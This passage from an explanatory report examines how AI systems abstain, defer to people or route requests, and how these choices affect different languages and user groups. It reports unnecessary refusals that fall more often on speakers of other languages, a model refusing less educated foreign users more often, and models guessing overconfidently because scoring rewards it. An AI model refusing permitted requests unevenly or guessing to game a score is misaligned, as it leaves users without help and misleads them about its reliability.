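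Sahoo and colleagues also tested whether a score that spreads refusals more evenly did better than adding random noise to the lead, which evens out refusals by making them less informed. For CLIP on NICO++, the strength score did worse than noise. An operator who sees more equal refusal rates should therefore check whether the system has become worse at choosing what to refuse.

### Reading confidence from a language model

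An image classifier assigns a probability to each option, but a chatbot writes free text. To estimate its confidence, developers can use the probabilities the model assigned to the words it wrote, or sample several answers and measure how well they agree. They can also ask the model for a percentage, ask it to check its own answer, or train a probe on its internal activity. *I-CALM* (2026) notes that confidence scores remain hard to calibrate for models that write free text.

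A confidence score is calibrated if it matches accuracy, so that answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.16 to 0.27 for the confidence that models stated in words and 0.03 to 0.11 for word probabilities. The probabilities had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers had adjusted them to fit observed accuracy. Even after accounting for the probabilities, stated confidence helped predict when a model would abstain.

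Calibration alone doesn't make a confidence score useful for abstaining. A chatbot that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its score can't be used to decide which answers to withhold. The psychiatric triage chatbots reported high confidence in nearly every answer, so a confidence threshold would have been almost useless for deciding when they should abstain.

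The best confidence score also varies by task. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared scores for a small Qwen model that answered only the 80% of questions on which it was most confident. On science questions, the error rate was 36.9% when confidence was measured by average word probability and 27.1% when the model checked its own answers. On questions about common misconceptions, self-checking reduced the error rate only from 44.4% to 39.5%, while summing the log-probabilities instead of averaging them reduced it to 37.5%.

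Confidence tends to be least useful where a model is weak. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) measured how often a model was more confident in a right prediction than in a wrong one. The rate ranged from about 40% to nearly 90% across tasks (50% is chance) and was higher on tasks the model did well. This resembles the problem with the worst groups in the image and text datasets, although it compares tasks instead of people.

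A language model may also fail to act on its confidence, even when that confidence is useful. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models didn't abstain as they should have when the penalty for wrong answers was raised, although their stated confidence ranked their answers just as well as before. An operator who wants a 90% threshold would therefore do better to apply it directly to the confidence score than to tell the model that wrong answers carry a high penalty.

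### Why models guess

Many tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a refusal. A guess with a 10% chance of success then earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) cites Kalai and colleagues, who attribute much of the overconfidence that models acquire in later training to such scoring. Training that rewards only right answers creates the same incentive to guess.

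Penalizing wrong answers reduces the incentive to guess. If a right answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses one, a guess with probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above 50%. By Chow's rule, the penalty would have to be nine points per error to raise the break-even point to 90%.

Jackson and colleagues, who work at the testing firm Artificial Analysis, use a one-point penalty in their benchmark of difficult factual questions. The original version had 6,000 questions in fields including law, health and software. Models answer without searching, under instructions to answer only if they are confident. The benchmark also reports what the firm calls a hallucination rate:

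hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong + partly right + declined)

The rate is the share of questions a model gets wrong out of those it doesn't answer correctly, not the share of its answers that are wrong. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, GPT-5 at high effort answered 39% of questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 81% of the rest, or about 49% of all questions.

The latest hallucination rates differ widely between leading models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, at maximum effort, guessed wrongly on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. The firm's October article, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, reports rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

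OpenAI's models had improved sharply before that. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) put the rate at 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis replaced some questions and revised others in October, so the later figure of 59% doesn't show that the newer model got worse. Developers' own figures can be even less comparable. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and then, within hours, 2%.

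A low rate doesn't by itself make a model useful, because a model can achieve one by declining to answer almost every question. One version of Artificial Analysis's leaderboard lists the lowest rate, 1%, for a model with about a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. A model with a high rate may still make few errors if it answers most questions correctly. A model with 65% accuracy and a rate of 59% gives wrong answers to about 21% of all questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku, with 16% accuracy and a rate of 26%, gave wrong answers to about 22%.

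*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out that a refusal counts as an error in overall accuracy, but as a success when systems are scored by the share of all questions they answer wrongly. Accuracy on the answered questions ignores refusals. The fairest way to compare two systems is by their error rates when they answer the same share of questions.

Models can hallucinate less by declining more questions. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B gave accurate descriptions equally often (38.8%), but Llama hallucinated in 30.0% of cases and Gemma in 58.7%, because Llama declined more. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half of the questions, which limits their usefulness. Refusals can also contain errors. *PhantomBench* (2026) checked 64 refusals to explain made-up concepts and found false claims about related subjects in 11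 of them.

None of these scores measures which users receive the guesses or the refusals. Two models with the same hallucination rate could distribute their errors very differently among users.

### One threshold in 51 languages

*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) notes that models tend to be less certain about groups under-represented in their training data. A system that uses the same confidence threshold for everyone can therefore refuse to answer for those groups more often, even when its answers would have been right. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three current commercial services from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity. Each service receives a message and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option.

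The researchers tested whether the services could identify what a user wanted from 1,000 requests of the kind people make to voice assistants, each sent in 51 languages. A request counted as handled if the top option had a probability of at least 0.9. When asked the time in English, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna chose the right option with a probability of 0.98. It also chose correctly in Swahili and Javanese, but with probabilities of 0.52 and 0.30, so both answers fell below the threshold and were held back.

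| | OpenAI | Microsoft | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all requests: English / lowest language | 78% / 60% | 88% / 58% | 88% / 69% |
| Errors among handled requests: English / highest language | 5.1% / 8.1% | 3.6% / 7.0% | 3.6% / 8.2% |
| Coverage: English / lowest language | 59% / 27% | 75% / 33% | 78% / 48% |

Without a threshold, the largest accuracy gap between English and another language was 18 to 30 points, depending on the service. Among handled requests, it was 3 to 5 points. Abstention therefore narrowed the accuracy gap, whereas on CelebA and MultiNLI it widened the gap. Speakers of other languages were instead disadvantaged by refusals, many of them unnecessary. OpenAI's service withheld a correct answer to 32% of all Swahili requests and 22% of all English requests.

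Part of this is a conditional effect, because it remains when the service gets the same request right in both languages. On such requests, the English version passed the threshold 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points more often on average. The requests were originally written in English, which might have favoured the English versions, so Yao and colleagues also tested requests that native speakers had written in 16 African languages. The gap grew to between 25.0 and 33.4 points, even though the English versions were the translations.

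A prompt that encourages caution can have a similar effect. In *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026), a prompt that alerted models to unsolvable maths problems made multilingual models wrongly decline more solvable problems in French and Greek than in English. But with an ordinary prompt, two Qwen3 models wrongly declined fewer in Greek than in English. Signals other than language can also cause extra refusals. Claude 3 Opus refused less educated foreign users more often on the same questions.

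### Confidence when the patient's identity changes

Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Calibrated?*, studied whether details about a patient affect models' confidence. They gave nine models 2,364 medical exam questions, then added a sentence about the patient's sexual orientation or religion, meant to be irrelevant to the answer. They measured confidence by how closely ten answers to the same question agreed.

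On multiple-choice questions, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell by 1.4 points when the sentence described the patient as homosexual and by 0.8 points when it described the patient as heterosexual. Without answer options, accuracy fell by 3.8 and 0.6 points, respectively. Some other models lost more accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. The medical model OpenBioLLM-70B, for example, lost 7.2 and 2.7 points.

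A confidence threshold would catch these extra errors only if confidence fell with accuracy. When the word "homosexual" was included, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell by 3.1 points, while its average confidence fell by 0.1. In one case, GPT-5.1 correctly attributed a patient's kidney failure to liver disease. When the patient was described as homosexual, it switched to an HIV-related cause and remained highly confident, although nothing in the case suggested HIV.

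Testoni and Calixto warn that such errors could undermine systems that rely on confidence, but they didn't apply a threshold and measure each group's accuracy. The language study did apply one, but it compared translations of short commands, not groups of people with different needs. The text models in the original five-dataset study predate modern chatbots, so its central result still needs to be tested directly on current language models by tracking each user group's accuracy as coverage falls. The existing evidence shows unequal coverage more clearly than falling accuracy.

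### When the mix of requests changes

A threshold can also fail a group because that group sends harder requests. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) used labelled examples to set a threshold meant to keep the error rate below 10%. They set it on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard science questions, then tested it on a set that was half hard questions.

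With a single threshold, the error rate exceeded the limit in 47% of trials for Qwen3-4B, 32% for Llama-3.1-8B and 15% for Gemma-3-4B. Many of these breaches were probably small, since Qwen's average error rate was 9.9%. Using a separate threshold for each level of difficulty eliminated the breaches for Qwen and Llama and reduced them to 11% of trials for Gemma. The researchers defined difficulty by the model's own confidence, which could have exaggerated the problem. When they used another model's confidence instead, the single threshold still failed in 31% to 39% of trials.

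This study grouped questions by difficulty and used small models, but the problem applies to groups of people too. If a company sets its threshold using typical customers, a group that sends more hard requests can receive more errors than the company promised, even if the system treats equally hard requests alike. Changing the prompt can also raise errors above the promised rate. When Salem and colleagues kept Qwen's threshold but asked it to reason step by step, its error rate rose to 20.3%. Setting a new threshold lowered the rate to 6.7%, but the model then answered only 36% of questions.

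### What fairer abstention requires

A company can choose how often its system abstains for each group. *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (Schreuder and Chzhen, 2021) presents a method for doing this on top of an existing yes-or-no classifier. The method also equalises, across groups, the share of favourable decisions among the cases the system decides. It adjusts its thresholds using examples from each group, but those examples don't need to be labelled with the right answers. This makes it practical for small groups, since labels are often the most expensive part of the data.

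The method needs to know which group each person belongs to when it makes a decision. A bank may have that information, but a chatbot usually can't tell whether a user is disabled or has little education, and asking may put people off. Equal refusal rates don't ensure equal accuracy. If the system is more confident in its errors for group B than for group A, refusing both groups at the same rate will still leave more errors in the answers group B receives.

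Setting a separate threshold for each group to reach the same error rate doesn't ensure equal coverage, and it needs correct labels. Yao and colleagues fitted one threshold per language with a target of 5% errors. English still had 17 to 19 percentage points more coverage than the average of the other languages, so the imbalance didn't come only from using the same threshold for every language. The fitted thresholds also missed the target about half the time on new requests.

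A reliable guarantee takes more data. To be 90% sure that the error rate is at most 5%, a tester needs at least 45 handled requests with no errors, because 0.95⁴⁵ is just under 0.1. With 300 labelled requests per language, a procedure of this kind could certify a threshold in 63% of trials for Microsoft's service, 55% for Perplexity's and 11% for OpenAI's. In the other trials, the system had to decline every request. Groups with the least data are therefore the most likely to get no automatic service.

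Changing the input can work better than changing the threshold. When Yao and colleagues first translated every request into English, the average gap on requests that a service got right in both languages shrank from 8.6–11.7 points to 0.8–1.4 points. With a common error target, however, English still had 7 to 14 points more coverage. Translation also can't help people whose requests are unusual for reasons other than language.

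Unequal abstention rates aren't always unfair. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) examined systems that predict whether pupils will answer a question correctly. With a target of 20%, abstention rates were 19–22% for every gender category, but rose from 15–18% in the younger year groups to 22–29% in the older ones. The paper attributes the age difference to older pupils' answers being harder to predict. Equalising the rates would mean giving older pupils less reliable predictions or withholding good ones from younger pupils.

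Every method that uses group labels protects only the groups someone has defined. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) points out that researchers usually check fairness for broad groups and can miss differences within them. A company might equalise refusal rates between English and Spanish speakers and never notice that its system refuses most Spanish speakers who ask about disability benefits. Checking every combination of language and topic would quickly leave too few cases in each, and a combination with fewer than 45 handled requests couldn't pass the certification test even if the system made no mistakes.

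## Passing difficult cases to people or stronger models

A system that defers passes the case to a person or another model to answer, while one that abstains leaves the user to look for help elsewhere. Whether deferring helps depends on how well the receiver handles that kind of case and on how much time, effort or money the handover takes.

### Comparing the model with the receiver

In the simplest version of Chow's rule for abstention, every refusal costs the same. In deferral, the cost varies from case to case, because the receiver is better at some cases than others. The system should defer when

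expected loss of the receiver + cost of handing over < expected loss of the model

Handing over a case takes staff time, makes the user wait and means explaining the problem again. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) presents a rule as the best possible for deciding when an already trained model should hand over a case.

Suppose a benefits chatbot gets 30% of hard cases wrong, a caseworker gets 10% wrong, and handing over 100 cases does as much harm as five wrong answers. Handing over 100 hard cases then does as much harm as 15 wrong answers, ten from the caseworker's mistakes and five from the handovers. If the chatbot kept those cases, it would get 30 wrong, so it should defer. On easy cases, the chatbot is wrong 4% of the time and the caseworker 2%. Handing over 100 of these does as much harm as seven wrong answers, compared with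 four if the chatbot keeps them, so it should answer them itself.

The chatbot's confidence alone can't determine whether it should defer. On another kind of hard case, it might also err 30% of the time while the caseworker errs 28% of the time, perhaps because the rules have just changed. Deferring then has an expected loss of 33 points, so the chatbot should keep the case. A confidence threshold would treat both kinds of case the same way.

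*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that is poor at detecting melanomas that lack pigment. If the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model should make the prediction despite its uncertainty. The paper also proves that learning to abstain is a special case of learning to defer, where the person or model that receives the deferred cases would do equally well on every case.

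### Training the model and the rule together

Madras and colleagues train a model and its deferral rule together, rather than adding the rule later. For each case, the model produces a prediction and a probability of passing the case to a decision-maker. Training counts the model's error if the model keeps the case and the decision-maker's error if the model passes it on, so training minimises the errors of the whole system.

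Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show why training a model together with the rule for deferring to an expert can work better than training the model alone. In their example, the data contain two groups, and the expert always gets the larger group right. The model can only separate right from wrong answers with a straight line, so if it is trained alone, it has to fit both groups and probably fails at both. Training it with the rule allows it to leave the larger group to the expert and be fitted mainly to the smaller one.

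Their method adds "defer" to the model's list of possible answers. If the correct answer is y and the expert's answer is m, the loss for that training example is

loss = −log p(y) − [m = y] × log p(defer)

The bracket equals 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise. Training therefore always rewards the correct answer, but rewards deferring only on examples the expert got right. Mozannar and Sontag prove that the ideal solution to this training problem defers exactly when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. Developers can also add a penalty for deferring.

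A model trained this way depends on the expert being available. In the two-group example, it would do badly on the larger group without the expert. Retraining a large language model for each team of caseworkers would also be expensive, so developers often leave the model unchanged and train only the deferral rule, as Soen and colleagues do.

### When the receivers are busy

The penalty for a handover grows with the queue. Suppose each person already waiting for the caseworker adds 2 points to the original 5.

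| People waiting | Handover cost | Cost of deferring | Cost of keeping the case | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 15 | 30 | Defer |
| 7 | 19 | 29 | 30 | Defer |
| 10 | 25 | 35 | 30 | Keep |

The chatbot passes a hard case to a caseworker on a quiet morning but keeps the same case on a busy afternoon, despite a 30% chance of answering it wrongly. Keeping the case is the better of two poor options, but the chatbot could still tell the user that its answer is uncertain and let them choose to wait for a caseworker.

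Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, using language models and a simulated queue of experts. Each handover can also delay people who join the queue later, so their rule counts future congestion as well as the current wait. The best policy hands over fewer cases as the queue grows.

In the main tests, the penalty was 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for an expert review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting case. The experts had a 35% chance of finishing a case in each round. With these penalties, the best policy is never to send the experts an answer that is at least 70% likely to be right, even when no other cases are waiting.

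The system also has to estimate how reliable the model is, but it gets feedback on an answer only when an expert reviews the case. If its early estimate for one kind of answer is too high, it may stop sending those cases to experts and so never get the feedback needed to correct the estimate. Saketos and colleagues propose an algorithm that avoids this by treating the model as less accurate than it appears until enough reviews show otherwise.

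Learning from reviews helped most on medical exam questions, where agreement among a model's answers poorly predicted whether they were right. Even when all 20 attempts agreed, Qwen3-4B was right only 79% of the time and the smaller Qwen3-0.6B only 68%. A policy that never learned from reviews and treated the level of agreement as the chance of being right had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best version of the algorithm.

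The simulation assumes that experts are always right and that every wrong answer does the same harm. The second assumption is a particular problem for vulnerable users. If a wrong answer does twice the usual harm to one applicant, keeping the case carries a penalty of 60 points. Deferring carries a penalty of 45 (20 for the caseworker's errors and 25 for the handover), so it is still the better choice with ten people waiting. But if waiting in the queue also does twice the usual harm, perhaps because the applicant faces eviction tomorrow, the handover penalty rises to 45 points (5 + 40) and the total for deferring rises to 65, which is worse than keeping the case. This applicant needs a place near the front of the queue, which a deferral threshold can't provide.

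### Biased or inconsistent receivers

The people who receive difficult cases may also treat some groups worse than others. Madras and colleagues tested their method on data for predicting whether defendants would reoffend and how ill patients were. They trained a second model to represent the human decision-maker and gave it extra information. They then made it inconsistent by reversing its decisions 30% of the time for one group, either younger defendants or male patients.

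The system learned to pass on fewer cases from that group and more from the other. It was more accurate than a system that learned to abstain without considering who would receive its cases. The most accurate deferring systems also had the highest accuracy for their worst-served subgroup. Deferring kept its advantage when the stand-in was strongly biased.

These results are only a demonstration, because the decision-makers were simulated. In the reoffending data, the simulated decision-maker was also given whether the defendant had gone on to reoffend violently. That gives away the answer for defendants who had, and no real judge could know it.

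The results suggest that equal handover rates can be the wrong goal. If caseworkers make more mistakes with one group, that group may be better off with the model, although its members would have less chance to explain their circumstances to a person. An operator also needs to know how often caseworkers are wrong for each group, which requires records of the correct outcomes as well as the caseworkers' decisions.

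### Hiding a prediction or flagging it

*Unequal Uncertainty* compares two ways of handling uncertain predictions when a person makes every final decision. Selective abstention hides the prediction from that person. Selective friction shows it with a yellow flag that prompts them to think more carefully. The article analyses both under UK law using hypothetical cases about a loan and the risk of reoffending, but includes no experiment.

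Models tend to be less certain about groups they have little data on. If a lender hid uncertain predictions from its loan officers, they would more often review those groups' applications without the model's help. An applicant from one of these groups could then wait longer than someone equally likely to repay, and the decision could depend more on which officer handles the file.

According to the article, direct discrimination is unlikely because a threshold based on uncertainty isn't a close enough substitute for race or sex. Indirect discrimination is more plausible. Under the Equality Act 2010, a lender would have to show that hiding the predictions was a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. That would be harder to show because a less restrictive option, the yellow flag, was available. The article therefore concludes that flagging is legally safer.

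Flagging difficult cases doesn't necessarily produce better decisions. At worst, the model tentatively favours an applicant but the lender rejects them, put off by the flag or influenced by prejudice. The article cites research by Angelova and colleagues in which most people's overrides of a model were no better than random or favoured groups that were already advantaged. People may also start to ignore flags that appear too often.

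When a chatbot hands a case to a caseworker, the service can similarly choose whether to show the chatbot's draft answer. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Bondi and colleagues in which seeing the model's prediction shifted people's judgments towards it. Showing the caseworker only the facts the chatbot has collected might reduce that risk and still save the user from repeating them.

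### How the selection of cases changes human judgment

Pesenti and colleagues tested whether the mix of deferred cases can itself cause human errors. They first applied three deferral methods to chest X-rays, where one class made up 3.2% of the training images. When set to defer 10% of all scans, the methods deferred 38% to 48% of the scans in that rare class. Whoever reviews the deferred scans could therefore see the rare class far more often than it appeared in the original mix.

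The researchers then asked people to sort 150 images of galaxies into "smooth" and "non-smooth". Their analysis included 226 participants, who received no feedback on their answers. One group saw equal numbers of each type, while in the other groups 90% of the images were of one type. The approximate figures in the table are calculated from the published averages.

| Images shown | Accuracy on smooth galaxies | Accuracy on non-smooth galaxies |
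|---|---|---|
| 90% smooth | 62% | 86% |
| Half of each | 72% | about 78% |
| 90% non-smooth | 79% | about 65% |

People did worst on whichever type they saw most often. Overall accuracy was 75% with the balanced set and 65% to 66% with the lopsided ones. The average of the two accuracies in each row fell only from 75% to 72–74%. So participants could still tell the galaxies apart about as well, but they expected a more even mix. When 90% of the images were smooth, they answered "smooth" only about 57% of the time.

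The researchers suggest that people distrust a long run of identical answers, as students sometimes do in multiple-choice exams. In the lopsided groups, participants who switched after a longer run were more likely to be wrong. This analysis was exploratory, and the participants were online volunteers. Experienced staff who learn the outcomes of their cases may adjust better.

The study concerned types of image, not groups of people, but a triage service could have the same problem. If a chatbot handed over mostly true emergencies, a nurse who expected a mix might downgrade some of them. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling receivers that the mix may be uneven. An operator should also measure receivers' errors on the cases handed to them. In the benefits example, if the caseworker's error rate rose from 10% to 20% on those cases, the largest handover penalty worth accepting would fall from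 20 points to 10.

### Routing to a stronger model

Many services pass difficult requests to a more expensive model. A program called a router chooses the model, usually before any model answers. Routers may base the choice on the length or topic of a request, its similarity to past requests, or each model's predicted accuracy and cost. In a cascade, a small model answers first, and the system passes the request to a larger model if the confidence score is low.

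OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that chose a model based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI trained it on users' preferences, on when they switched models, and on measured correctness. Smaller versions of the models handled queries after users reached their usage limit. Users who don't recognise a poor answer are less likely to switch models, so such a router may learn less from the poor answers they receive.

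*Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial routers in 14 settings on 800 tasks, including coding, mathematics and office work. None did better than choosing at random between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Opus 5 at the same total cost. The routers scored 1.0 to 10.5 percentage points lower, and the difference was within the margin of error for only one of them.

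The routers' choices had little to do with a task's difficulty, which the researchers measured by the share of models that failed it. The correlation between difficulty and the strength of the chosen model, on a scale from −1 to 1, never exceeded 0.20. Most routers sent nearly all the tasks from a given source to the same model, which suggests that they selected models by the kind of task rather than its difficulty.

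The usual measures of a router, accuracy and cost, do little to reward sending the hardest tasks to the strongest model. The formula from item response theory shows why. Suppose a weak model has ability 0 and a strong one has ability 2.

| Difficulty of the task | Weak model succeeds | Strong model succeeds | Gain from the strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (easy) | 88% | 98% | 10 points |
| 1 (moderately hard) | 27% | 73% | 46 points |
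| 4 (very hard) | 2% | 12% | 10 points |

Passing work to a stronger model helps most on tasks of medium difficulty, because both models usually succeed on easy tasks and fail on very hard ones. In one experiment by Wang and colleagues, accuracy was 6.3 points higher when the strong model took tasks between the 60th and 80th percentiles of difficulty than when it took the hardest fifth.

Under the deferral rule, it can be correct to leave the hardest tasks with the weak model if the strong model is the only other option. But users with those requests then get an answer that is almost certainly wrong. They need help from a person, or at least to be told that the system can't help.

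Routing to reduce cost also favours tasks with short answers. In the same study, giving the strong model the fifth of tasks with the shortest answers was only 1.6 points less accurate than giving it the hardest fifth, and cost 1.5% as much. In five of the 14 settings, routers tended to choose cheaper models for tasks with longer answers. Someone with linked debt and housing problems probably needs a long answer, so a router that saves money this way may leave them with a weaker model.

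Wang and colleagues, who work at the AI company Fastino Labs, also built a router that followed difficulty more closely. It was no more accurate than choosing between models at random for the same cost, because routing between two well-chosen models left little accuracy to gain. Better routing may therefore change who gets the strong model more than it raises average accuracy.

### Errors on hard requests

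Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. The best methods had almost the same accuracy, and all fell 10 to 30 points short of a perfect router, which would pick a model that could answer the question whenever one existed. The researchers called a question hard if only a few of the models could answer it. Averaged over 12 routers, the shortfall was 5 to 12 times as large on hard questions as on easy ones. On one benchmark, 14% of the questions were hard, and they accounted for 65% of the shortfall.

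Part of this difference follows from the definition, since a random choice would also usually fail when few models can answer correctly. But the routers also tended to pick models that were strong overall, even when a different model had the right answer. Training eight of the routers on more data, with larger and better-tuned components, raised accuracy by only 1.24 points on average. Lu and colleagues suggest that routers may need to see part of a model's attempt, because the question alone provides too little information.

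A model's internal activity may also help identify which questions to pass on. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* used probes of this activity to route questions, and in some configurations the router performed nearly as well as a perfect one. The probes became less reliable when models reasoned for longer, which is how many systems now handle hard questions.

A small model's confidence can also be a poor guide to which questions it should pass to a stronger model. Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, tested cascades built from three pairs of small open models. Low confidence helped identify correctable errors in reading comprehension and topic classification, but it was almost useless on harder questions of knowledge and reasoning. Even among the fifth of answers in which the small models were most confident, 63% to 86% were wrong.

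### Who gets the stronger model

Hossen and colleagues also compared English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. When the cascade sent the half of all questions with the lowest confidence to the larger model, the gap in escalation rates between the most and least escalated languages ranged from 3 to 30 percentage points. English questions were escalated least often on average, 44% of the time, and their accuracy was 1.35 points lower than it would have been if all languages had been escalated at the same rate. No language was always the worst off.

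When commercial services abstained, by contrast, a single threshold withheld more answers from speakers of other languages. A system that escalates when its confidence is low can give users a better model instead of withholding an answer. Giving every language the same escalation rate made no clear difference to overall accuracy in seven of the nine combinations of models and tasks, and it didn't consistently narrow the accuracy gap between languages.

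A router that treats short requests as easy can put English learners at a disadvantage. Koul (2026), in *Register Bias in Complexity-Based Large Language Model Routing*, compared 37,704 sentences by English learners with corrected versions. The learner's version went to a weaker model than the corrected version in 1,272 cases and to a stronger one in 474. Learners often leave out articles and prepositions, which makes their sentences shorter. The effect was consistent but small, and the router sent both versions to the same model in about 95% of pairs.

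Koul found the same tendency with questions that software had rewritten in African American English and Indian English. Measures of reading difficulty and sentence structure didn't show it consistently and sometimes favoured the non-standard version. Developers could therefore reduce the problem by choosing a different signal.

Accuracy didn't measurably fall on the questions that the router sent to weaker models. But even Claude Opus, a strong model, did worse on the rewritten questions, answering 60.2% correctly in standard English, 52.3% in African American English and 48.4% in Indian English. Sending everyone's questions to the strongest model would therefore leave much of the gap.

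Koul and Hossen and colleagues used routers they set up themselves, while Wang and colleagues tested commercial routers but didn't divide the results by user group. These studies show how routing can treat groups differently, but not how often commercial routers do.

### Reaching a person in a live service

Mozannar and Sontag describe large online platforms where software already removes content that clearly breaks the rules and human moderators screen the rest. These platforms arrange the handover themselves, but a person using a chatbot at a bank or benefits office may have to ask for a human, and may not know how.

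An operator's reported figures can overstate how many problems its chatbot solves. Suppose 1,000 people contact a benefits office and the chatbot ends 800 of the conversations without involving staff. It solved the problem in 650 of them, and in the other 150 the person gave up. The office can still report that the chatbot handled 80% of contacts. Making it harder to reach staff would raise that figure further, and people with hard cases would be the most likely to be left without help.

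Automation can also free staff to work on those cases. If staff used to spend six minutes on each of the 1,000 contacts, they worked 100 hours. They can now spend 20 minutes with each of the 200 people who reach them and still have about 33 hours left. Those hours would allow 13 minutes with each of the 150 people who gave up, but the office could cut the hours instead.

The studies in this section don't follow real callers through a handover, so they can't show which outcome is more common in contact centres, banks or advice services. To find out, operators would have to report how many callers asked for a person, how many reached one, how long they waited and whether their problem was solved.

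A rule based on the chatbot's own uncertainty will also miss problems the chatbot doesn't detect. In the Indiana referral test, the models rarely detected that a user's contradictory statements needed clarifying, so nothing prompted them to hand those users over. A service can reduce this risk by letting users ask for a person at any point, however confident the chatbot is.
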